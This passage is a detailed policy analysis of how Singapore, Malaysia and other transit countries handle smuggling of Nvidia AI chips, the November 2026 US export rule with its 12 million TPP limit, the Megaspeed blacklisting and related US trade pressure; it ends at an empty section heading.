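"We do not enforce America's export controls," Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026, adding that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore's own Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows multilateral agreements such as those of the UN Security Council, while the US controls on AI chips are unilateral. In 2025, minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls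 but expected companies to take them into account, CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports.

Lying to a supplier to get goods, however, is fraud under Singaporean law, whatever the goods are. American rules push server makers to ask who will use their machines. Singapore can prosecute a buyer who answers falsely, without having to prove that a chip reached China or that anyone broke US law.

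The Aperia case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers leaving for Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said no foreign government had asked for the investigation (Gao and Hawkins, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025). Police investigated 22 people and companies and charged the first three people in February 2025. By November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies.

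| Accused | Companies charged | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Jenny Lim | Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would use the servers; laundered part of the proceeds |
| Li Ming | Luxuriate Your Life | Told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was its employee |
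| Shi Bingzhe | Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Acquired 917 servers that there was reason to think were proceeds of Aperia's fraud |

The Aperia officers allegedly made the false statements from November 2023 to February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026). Police allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house worth S$55 million (about US$43 million), which he is barred from selling for now. Li also faces charges of fraudulent trading and of helping someone access another company's bank account without permission.

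Wei has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the charges wrong (Сизов, 2026, *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of wrongdoing. They allege that the server makers were lied to.

The charges against Shi, filed on November 13, 2026, extend the case to Aperia's customers. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, which bought the 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. He faces one charge for each transaction, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports. If Aperia got the servers by fraud, they are proceeds of crime, and a company that buys them with reason to suspect this also commits an offence. This could worry resellers, because a buyer further down the chain may now be liable even if somebody else signed the false form.

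Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the servers were worth over US$100 million in total and that Shi and his two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027. The total works out at roughly $110,000 per server, well under half the price of the H100 servers in the Lui case. Many of the servers in Shi's case may have been weaker machines, which would fit with the authorities saying that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips without claiming that all of them did.

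They have also not established where the servers went. Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said in March 2025 that investigators had found no evidence that the chips had reached the Malaysian data center that supposedly bought them, according to The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). US officials believed that the chips had gone on to China.

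Each fraud charge in Singapore carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the export-control count in the Supermicro case, but the charge applies only if somebody has lied. If a supplier doesn't ask who the user is, or the buyer answers truthfully and sells the servers a year later, there may be no fraud to prosecute. Prosecutors also need the supplier's records, which are often abroad, to show what the buyer said.

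### Thailand, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan

Thailand's law resembles Malaysia's. A 2019 act covers the export, re-export, transit and transshipment of goods related to weapons of mass destruction, so it is hard to use against a trader with a commercial customer in China. The best-known cases involving the Thai route are American prosecutions. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the obvious course for Thai prosecutors would be to pursue the Bangkok buyer for lying to its supplier, just as Singapore's prosecutors have pursued lies told to suppliers.

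As of 2025, Indonesia had no comprehensive law on exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), so its customs officers had fewer legal powers than Malaysia's. Indonesia's role in the chip trade has mostly been to host data centers, and an export law would not stop them from renting chips to Chinese customers.

The United Arab Emirates controls goods linked to weapons proliferation under a 2021 decree, but the US license requirement matters more there because it lets US officials review the buyer before any chips arrive. In a May 2025 agreement with Washington, the Emirates also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, which goes further than anything Singapore has offered.

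Taiwan can check the chips at the start of the journey because it makes most of them. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of companies its exporters can't supply without permission. But a permit covers only the journey the exporter declares. Gigabyte says it had every permit it needed for the rack that ended up in Shanghai.

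### Who knows where the chips are

On December 1, 2026, Johari told the Malaysian parliament that the government lacked the basic information it needed to enforce the new US restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of the buyers, and wanted to record them in a public registry and check whether their equipment later left the country.

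Malaysian law gives the government little information about the AI chips in the country. Importers of AI chips need no license, and data centers do not have to tell the government who their customers are. Customs presumably has a declaration for every server that formally enters the country, but a declaration for "computers" does not identify the chips inside. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia therefore has information about Malaysian data centers that the Malaysian government lacks.

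Officials could use a buyer list to decide whom to visit in ordinary cases, but it would help less against chains of resellers. In the Lui case, Nvidia's records would probably have led them to an American company, not the Malaysian one that received the servers.

Johari also plans a law that would make data center operators disclose their identity, location, electricity use and number of imported GPUs. Electricity use may be the most useful item because it is hard to fake. If an operator's meter shows only a tenth of the power its reported chips need for months, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. The law would cover only GPUs under US export controls, and the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that confidentiality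 agreements bind most operators.

Meanwhile, the government has told data centers not to host or serve the seven Megaspeed-related companies that the US blacklisted in November, The Straits Times reports. By November 30 it had also directed operators that use chips made with 5-nanometer or finer technology to follow the new BIS rule. That cut-off differs from the American one, which is based mainly on computing power. Nvidia's A100, which the US has restricted since 2022, is a 7-nanometer chip and would fall outside the instruction. For an operator that ignored these instructions, losing its American suppliers would probably be a greater risk than action in a Malaysian court.

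Singapore has also complained about missing information. Its police wanted Supermicro's records to check what Megaspeed had declared, but the home affairs ministry says Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials raised this with US authorities in July 2025, and Wong later said that "not all" of the information they had asked for was provided. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, digital minister Josephine Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons to withhold information. One possible reason is that US prosecutors were already investigating people at Supermicro, whom they charged eight months later.

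Singapore and Malaysia also seem to have exchanged little information about the route they were both investigating. Singapore says it sought information from the countries that the servers went to, and it had publicly mentioned a request to Malaysia in March 2025. But Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on November 13, 2026 that his government had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the US. The earlier request may have been informal or about a different company.

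### Sovereignty and self-interest

Host governments have principled reasons not to enforce American rules, which their parliaments did not vote on and which Washington can change without asking them. China was also Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, accounting for 17.7% of Malaysian trade. Wan Ahmad Fayhsal, an opposition member of parliament, asked in November whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China if the US did, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. On December 1 Anwar said that he would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing and making chips in Malaysia while American companies did so.

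US approvals of chip sales to China strengthen this argument. A Malaysian trader on trial for sending H200s to Shanghai could fairly ask why an American seller was able to get a license for the same chip.

The opposing argument is that the chips come with conditions and nobody has to buy them. Johari has taken roughly this position, saying that anyone who wants American GPUs must follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Because the obligation falls on the buyer, Malaysia can cooperate without conceding that US law applies on its territory. The argument doesn't settle whether Malaysian police and customs should spend their time checking that buyers meet the conditions.

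Malaysia has economic reasons to check anyway. Data center and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and they depend on a supply of American chips that smuggling puts at risk. But strict checks on who rents the chips could drive away Chinese customers, who account for about half of the country's data center demand, according to people in the industry. The government therefore has more to gain from stopping smuggled chips at the airport than from asking data centers about their customers.

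Singapore has less to lose from being strict, because few of the chips billed there ever arrive. Wong said the country could manage the effect of the new US rule on transshipment. He was more concerned about the chips that Singaporean companies use, and said the government knew exactly where those were, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A small trading hub also has a long-term reason to refuse to enforce other countries' controls, because China could demand that it enforce Chinese ones too. Wong proposed that Singapore share information through a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". Singapore would then have to decide how much to tell US officials about companies that had broken no Singaporean law.

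## The US rule of November 2026 and the blacklisting of intermediaries

The transit countries' own laws leave large gaps, and in November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on chips going to them. A rule in force since November 19 requires a US license for many sales of AI chips to five countries, and for sales to any data center abroad that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. On November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies by adding them to its Entity List.

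BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes its own rules. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Because of a presidential order, BIS uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", but the term refers to the same chips.

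### Four questions for a seller

A seller can work through the rule in this order:

1. Is the item covered? The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers and racks that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.
2. Where is it going? A sale to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license. Sales to China and to the other countries in the older control groups already did.
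3. Who is the buyer's ultimate parent? An American parent removes the license requirement for the five countries, and the seller files monthly reports instead. A Chinese parent means that the seller needs a license anywhere in the world, as it has since 2023.
4. Who will use the computing power? If a data center will supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies, the seller needs a license, wherever the data center is and whoever owns it.

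A shipment to a Japanese-owned data center in Osaka with only Japanese customers meets all four requirements and needs neither a license nor a report. A company with an American parent is exempt only from the five-country requirement. If a US cloud company orders chips for Johor and plans to rent them to ByteDance, the 12 million limit still applies.

### The license requirement for five countries

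BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement also covers sales inside each country, so a cloud company in Johor needs US permission to sell its used H100 servers to another in Kuala Lumpur.

Physical shipments like the ones in the smuggling cases now need a license, so an official reviews them before they leave. The 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in 2024 needed no license for that trip. Today they would, and the official reviewing the application could ask why a transshipment company wanted them. Goods already on their way on November 19 may finish the journey under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

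Officials decide applications case by case. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A buyer cannot change its government's record, so if a university in Penang wants a few hundred chips, officials will also weigh Malaysia's narrow permit rule. This gives the five governments a reason to tighten their laws, because doing so would help every honest importer in their countries.

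Some countries that have faced US controls for longer now get easier terms. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), Vietnam and Saudi Arabia are in the older control groups, where applications from ordinary buyers start with a presumption of approval. Applications for Malaysia and Singapore start with no presumption either way. On paper, a Vietnamese data center therefore has a better chance of a license than a Malaysian one, though BIS may treat them alike in practice.

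The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If buyers shift their orders from Malaysia to the Philippines, for example, the US can add the Philippines without rewriting the rule.

Most license exceptions, which let sellers ship without applying for a license, do not apply to the five countries. One that still applies covers companies that manufacture advanced computing products, which should help firms that test and package chips in Malaysia. Chip designers in the five countries, however, face a new obstacle. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule removes two ways of showing otherwise when the designer is in one of the five countries. A Malaysian designer, for example, generally needs approved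 or authorized status with the US first. BIS mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from using local fronts to have their own AI chips made abroad, but honest designers in the region must meet the same requirement.

### American buyers and the Emirates

The seller needs no license for the five countries if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft or Google can therefore equip a data center in Johor much as before, while a Malaysian competitor's supplier must first get a license. The seller must report each month's license-free sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

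On that schedule, the first reports were due on December 1, 2026. The same day, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that his government did not know who was importing the chips. BIS will now have much of that information, through the reports on American buyers and the license applications required for everyone else.

A front company could use the exemption if it had American headquarters. Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in the Gatekeeper case, would meet the headquarters test on paper, and its supplier could ship chips for it to Malaysia without a license. The monthly reports would show BIS how much such a company was buying, but only after delivery. The exemption may also change, since President Trump has recently spoken of restricting the data centers that US companies run abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas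 Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear what policy might follow.

BIS treats the United Arab Emirates differently, by naming the buyers it trusts. In July 2026 it moved the country out of two groups that mark proliferation risks and into a group of favored partners, but kept the license requirement for AI chips. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) explains that companies may sell without a license only if the recipient and every user are on an approved list. The list contains the Emirati government's agencies, certain American AI companies and two local companies, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027. BIS reviews applications for other buyers with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman.

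BIS once justified its controls on chip sales to the Emirates by the risk of diversion to China, as it now does for Malaysia. It later relaxed those controls, citing the Emirates' May 2025 agreement with Washington and the two countries' military ties. Malaysia or Thailand could seek a similar bargain, although the Emirates had much more to offer as a military partner.

### The 12 million TPP limit

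The second half of the rule applies in every country outside the United States. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center provides or will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. No license exception applies, and officials decide case by case.

The limit of 12 million TPP is low for a data center. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, are enough to exceed it. Those servers would cost about $27 million at the price in the Lui case. Because the limit is on computing power, it takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s, which are newer chips. Large customers now buy racks of 72 chips, and four B300 racks exceed the limit. By the S&P analyst's conversion, 12 million TPP needs about one megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS asked exporters to look closely at data centers above ten megawatts.

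An operator cannot get under the limit by splitting chips between sites that work together. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network as if they were one facility. A digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could get around the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, since none of them would exceed it. The company could run five separate jobs, but would struggle to train one large model, because training chips have to exchange data constantly.

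The rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the computing power it supplies to different Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in the summary to computing power supplied to "companies", which suggests a total, but in the background section to power supplied to "an entity". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists this among the rule's unresolved questions. Until BIS answers it, an operator with two Chinese tenants renting 500 H100s each, nearly 16 million TPP together, would be wise to assume it has crossed the limit.

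The limit on "Chinese-headquartered" customers also covers customers from Macau and from every country under a US arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the embargoed countries include Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Myanmar. A Thai data center therefore has to count what it rents to companies from neighboring Cambodia and Myanmar.

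Indirect customers count as well. If a Singapore startup rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, or merely supplies that company with a model, the computing power may count as supplied "for" the Shenzhen company. An operator may therefore have to find out who its customers' customers are, but many existing rental contracts give it no right to ask.

Sellers have to check two layers of the chain. BIS expects a server maker to obtain the data center's own customer checks and be able to show them to officials. Those checks must cover direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, which BIS says it included to keep companies from escaping through spin-offs and restructurings. This wording fits customers like Megaspeed, which has Chinese origins and disputed ownership. Holland & Knight notes that the wording appears to extend the usual test, based on where the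 ultimate parent has its headquarters, to cover control as well as ownership.

If a data center cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller clears up the doubt before shipping. Confidentiality agreements reportedly bind most operators in Malaysia, so many will have to choose between honoring those agreements and getting chips. Sellers also can no longer defend themselves by saying that they never met the final user. But a seller can still receive a false customer list, just as Supermicro allegedly received false leases.

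BIS exempts computing power that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, because it does not see the same threat in them. These systems rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A company that relies on the exemption has to file information with BIS.

ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, could benefit a great deal, but only if it keeps its recommendation machines separate. A cluster that both ranks videos and trains a chatbot does not qualify, even if it does the two jobs at different times. The same GPUs can do both, and a cloud provider often cannot see what its customer is running, so the exemption depends largely on customers reporting their use honestly.

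The National Law Review notes that the limit does not apply to data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. This rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company that has to give up 900 chips in Johor from renting 900 in Virginia.

### A data center in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor has 2,000 H100s, all bought lawfully before the rule, and rents some of them to an AI developer in Hangzhou. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. If the developer rents 600, the total is 600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200 TPP, which is under the limit. If it rents 900, the total is 14,248,800 TPP, and the data center has exceeded the limit by 143 chips.

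| What the data center does | TPP rented | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 600 H100s to the developer | 9.5 million | No license for the service |
| Raises this to 900 after November 19, 2026 | 14.2 million | Needs a license first |
| Has rented out 900 since before the rule | 14.2 million | Needs a license by February 17, 2027 |
| Rents out 900 only for recommending videos | 14.2 million | Files information with BIS |
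| Rents 600 B300s to the developer instead | 32.4 million | Needs a license |
| Owns 1,000 H100s in all and rents out 600 | 9.5 million | May still have needed a license when it bought them |

When the developer goes from 600 chips to 900, the machines stay in the same hall with the same owner, and only the developer's share of them changes. BIS counts the change as a transfer within Malaysia, so the data center has to apply for the license, even if it bought the machines second-hand and never dealt with an American company. Sellers that ship without a license must now warn buyers about this requirement.

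The last row comes from the 50% test in BIS's reading of its 2023 rule. A customer with 600 chips uses 30% of a hall of 2,000 chips but 60% of a hall of 1,000, so in the smaller hall the older rule applies even though the total is below 12 million TPP. A small operator can therefore face tighter restrictions than a large one for renting out the same number of chips. It would probably also find it harder to get a license, since BIS reviews applications under the older rule with a presumption of denial.

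In each of these cases, the Johor data center needs a license to buy another 200 chips, because it is in Malaysia and its parent is not American. An American owner would need no license for the purchase as long as it rented no more than 757 H100s to Chinese customers.

### Services that were already running

The rule has no exemption for existing contracts. A data center that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must have a license within 90 days of November 19, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates as February 17, 2027. A pending application is not enough. BIS does not define "significant volume" here, but A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

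An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, or spare parts and support from an American supplier. A company that has all the machines it wants and a long contract with one Chinese customer has less to lose. A201, the Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 with one large Chinese customer, still needs more servers. Its planned servers would exceed the limit many times over, and its suppliers cannot deliver any more of them without a license.

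The license requirement for existing rentals is also the part of the rule most open to challenge. WilmerHale writes that BIS appears to be claiming more authority than before under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because it would be regulating a service that foreign companies sell to each other. It adds that the outgoing Congress described the Remote Access Security Act as an expansion of BIS's powers.

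BIS can answer that the chips remain under US jurisdiction wherever they are, and that export licenses have always depended on what the goods are for. The law firm Wiley describes the rule as narrowing BIS's 2009 position without overturning it entirely, and renting out smaller amounts still needs no license. A court might accept these arguments for new shipments but hesitate to apply the rule to installed servers that nobody has moved or altered. But a Malaysian operator that wanted to challenge the rule would have to sue in the United States, and could lose its suppliers long before the court ruled.

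BIS can still change the rule after the comment period, but the deadline falls only 29 days after comments close. In late November, lawyers were telling clients to document how they count TPP and to raise the open questions with BIS. Nvidia has halted server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

### The threat to governments

Most of the rule is addressed to companies, but in one sentence of its summary BIS writes that the Commerce Department will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider a range of consequences.

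| Threatened consequence | Who would feel it | What it would change for the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Import restrictions | Exporters to the US in any industry | Would extend the dispute well beyond chips |
| New license requirements for advanced chips | Local buyers of chips | Little, as they already have one |
| A lower status in the US export control system | Importers of many kinds of controlled goods | Fewer exceptions, and stricter review in the worst case |
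| Entity List designations and temporary export bans | Named companies and people | Already happening to companies linked to Megaspeed |

New license requirements are mainly a warning to countries not yet on the list. The strongest remaining threats against Malaysia or Singapore are a lower status and import restrictions. Import restrictions would hurt factories that have never handled a GPU, and the US would need powers outside BIS's export rules to impose them.

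The effect of a lower status depends on which group a country is moved into. The Emirates' promotion made more license exceptions available for goods with possible missile, chemical or biological uses, and a demotion would presumably make fewer available. But Malaysia might find it easier to get AI chips if the US moved it into the same group as Vietnam, where applications start with a presumption of approval. Moving it into the arms-embargo group would bring a presumption of denial, although that would be an extraordinary step against a country that hosts so many American factories.

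BIS does not say in that sentence what it means to "tolerate" evasion. A government might know about the smuggling and ignore it, lack the legal power to stop it, or not know about it. Malaysia lacks the data to enforce the rule but is drafting a law to collect that data. Singapore declines to enforce American controls but is prosecuting people for allegedly lying to server makers. Neither government looks indifferent, but a critic in Washington could describe either as tolerating evasion.

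The vagueness is useful to the US, because a government that doesn't know exactly what the US will tolerate has a reason to be especially cautious. Malaysia's instruction to data centers to follow the BIS rule, which no Malaysian law required, may be an example. But the vagueness also means that a cooperating government has no assurance that the US will credit its efforts, while it has to explain to its voters why it is enforcing a foreign rule.

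### The Megaspeed listings

The Commerce Department announced the new Entity List additions on November 23, 2026, and they took effect immediately. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the seven companies as Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS listed them because of the risk that they would divert advanced computing products. A listing is an administrative decision, not a criminal conviction. The Justice Department is running a separate criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

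Sending these companies goods subject to US export rules now requires a license, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). This goes further than the five-country requirement in two ways. Speedmatrix has almost no chance of getting a license, while an ordinary Malaysian data center has a real one. The listing also covers all goods subject to US export rules, so even an American-made network switch or a replacement server part needs a license. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

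The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has, or stop it from renting them to customers below the 12 million limit. Malaysia went further than the US when it told data centers not to host or serve the seven companies, because a cloud company needs a data center to run its servers. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing matters more for other suppliers, such as resellers and server makers.

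Chris McGuire, the former US official who also criticized the approvals for China, objected that the Commerce Department had listed Megaspeed without the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Since TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, McGuire argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get them.

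Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes McGuire's objection for the most powerful chips, because the foreign direct product rule already covers them wherever they are made. The listing therefore applies to an H200 from Taiwan, as does the presumption of denial. The objection is stronger for weaker chips and other electronics from Asian factories, which only Footnote 4 would have covered. McGuire thought the omission of Footnote 4 might be an oversight or a deliberate choice to limit the measure.

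Apex Enterprise Solutions differs from the other targets because it is a lender and belongs to Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Apex lent money to Speedmatrix in 2024 and took the company's entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of roughly $2.14 billion at the end of that year, according to corporate filings. The Financial Times also reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner.

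Alibaba called the listing an error, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the listing by every legal means. The reported loan does not contradict Alibaba's claims. A lender can finance a data center without touching its servers, and a company that expects to rent the computing power has an ordinary reason to help pay for it. But if Speedmatrix had defaulted, an Alibaba subsidiary could have taken over a business full of chips that no supplier could have sold the subsidiary without a license. BIS also reads the 2023 rule as covering purchases in which a Chinese company is indirectly the buyer, and investigators may ask whether the loan made Alibaba one.

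The listing changes little about selling AI chips to Apex, because sellers already needed a license due to its Chinese parent. It matters more as a warning to lenders. Any Chinese company that finances a data center in Malaysia or Thailand now has to consider that the US might blacklist it for the loan, even if it never planned to receive a chip. Alibaba itself is not on the Entity List, and the US had approved the sale of 75,000 AI chips to it only months earlier.

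The Commerce Department was slow to act. It had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. On November 13 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Megaspeed was still not listed. Republican and Democratic senators also demanded explanations after the listing. The department may have delayed partly to avoid alerting Megaspeed that it was under scrutiny, but Megaspeed had known that since BIS inspected it in 2025.

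### The suspended affiliates rule

BIS had to list the seven companies by name because a listing does not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries. If Megaspeed set up a company in Jakarta, the Entity List would not restrict it until BIS added it. A seller would still need a license to ship it AI chips, because Indonesia is one of the five countries, but the application would not face the presumption of denial. The new company could also buy less sensitive American equipment freely.

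The affiliates rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, would close this gap. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed companies' stakes are added together, so 30% held by one and 20% by another are enough. If Megaspeed and Apex held those stakes in the Jakarta company, the restrictions would apply to it from its first day.

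The rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, until November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On the last day of the suspension, BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS has not withdrawn or changed the rule, which will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no real reason for the extension, but the new date matches the end of the truce.

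Even when in force, the affiliates rule would miss some of the relationships in the Megaspeed case. It depends on ownership, so it would not cover a company that a listed firm controls through directors or contracts while owning less than half. A lender's claim on the whole business, such as Apex reportedly had on Speedmatrix, is not ownership. The rule extends restrictions from owners to the companies they own, so listing Apex would not restrict Alibaba. American companies are exempt whoever owns them.

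If the rule returns, sellers in Southeast Asia would still have a lot of work to do. They can currently check a customer's name against a published list, but they would have to find out who owns each customer, and who owns those owners, for every product under US export rules. Whether they have to start in January depends largely on trade talks between Washington and Beijing.

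## Trade pressure on transit countries from Washington and Beijing

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The president or another agency would have to impose the restrictions under a trade law, and they could affect exports such as clothing, furniture or machinery. China can also put pressure on these countries, because its laws penalize companies that help enforce foreign restrictions against Chinese companies.

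Neither government appears so far to have restricted a transit country's other trade over AI chips. But the United States already has tariffs on all five countries for other reasons, and has proposed higher ones for four of them.

### US laws that could restrict imports

Until February 2026 the president's quickest tool was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies. Trump used it for tariffs on nearly every country and for "secondary tariffs", which punish one country for trading with another. One was a 25% tariff on India over Russian oil, in effect from August 2025 to February 2026, according to White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision* (2026). A tariff on Malaysia for letting chips through to China would have worked the same way.

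On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The law still lets the president block or prohibit transactions with foreigners in a declared emergency (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). He could therefore try to use it to ban a Malaysian company's goods altogether, but not to put a 5% tariff on them. Banning the whole country's goods is a less believable threat because it would hurt American buyers too.

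Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the US to restrict imports that threaten national security, following an investigation by the Commerce Department. Since January 2026, the US has used this law to charge a 25% tariff on advanced logic chips within certain limits of performance and memory speed. Chips for American data centers are exempt. The president also reserved the right to extend the tariff to other chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

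Malaysia's chip exports to the US were still free of tariffs in October, according to its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani (Malaysiakini, *Eksport semikonduktor Malaysia ke AS bebas tarif, kedudukan negara kekal selamat*, 2026). US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wants a broad chip tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the US (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). As of late November, the US had not announced the rates.

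A broad chip tariff would probably be the most painful threat to Malaysia, because chips made up 28% of its exports to the US in 2024, or 56.2 billion ringgit (about $14 billion at today's exchange rate). Rates can differ between countries. Taiwan has negotiated a zero rate within a quota and at most 15% on chips beyond it, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. The US could refuse similar terms to a country that it accuses of tolerating evasion of export controls. A rarely used section of the 1962 act that authorizes such tariffs also lets the president restrict imports from a company that breaks a national-security export control, but that would not affect the country's other exporters.

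Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US to impose tariffs when the US Trade Representative (USTR) finds that a foreign government's conduct is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce. On July 24, 2026, the US used it to impose tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies that, in USTR's view, fail to keep out goods made with forced labor. These tariffs replaced a temporary 10% Section 122 surcharge that expired that day after 150 days, according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026).

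The July forced-labor tariffs are the closest model for punishing a government that tolerates chip smuggling. An importer pays even if it can prove that nobody used forced labor to make its goods. The tariffs are meant to push governments into adopting and enforcing their own bans on forced-labor imports, according to the National Law Review's *Administration Imposes Broad Forced-Labor Section 301 Tariffs as Section 122 Surcharge Expires*. The Star's *Trump imposes new 12.5% tariff on Singapore* (2026) reports that the tariff covers about a third of Singapore's domestic exports to the US.

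A similar case over chips would be legally awkward, because USTR would have to explain how smuggling burdens US commerce when the smuggled Nvidia servers are American products that somebody has paid for. It could argue that diversion helps Chinese competitors, but that is mainly a security argument. Courts have usually upheld Section 301 tariffs but have not yet ruled on the July ones. On September 30, a panel of the Court of International Trade heard a challenge to those tariffs, which argued in part that USTR had made no findings about individual countries.

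### The tariffs proposed in November

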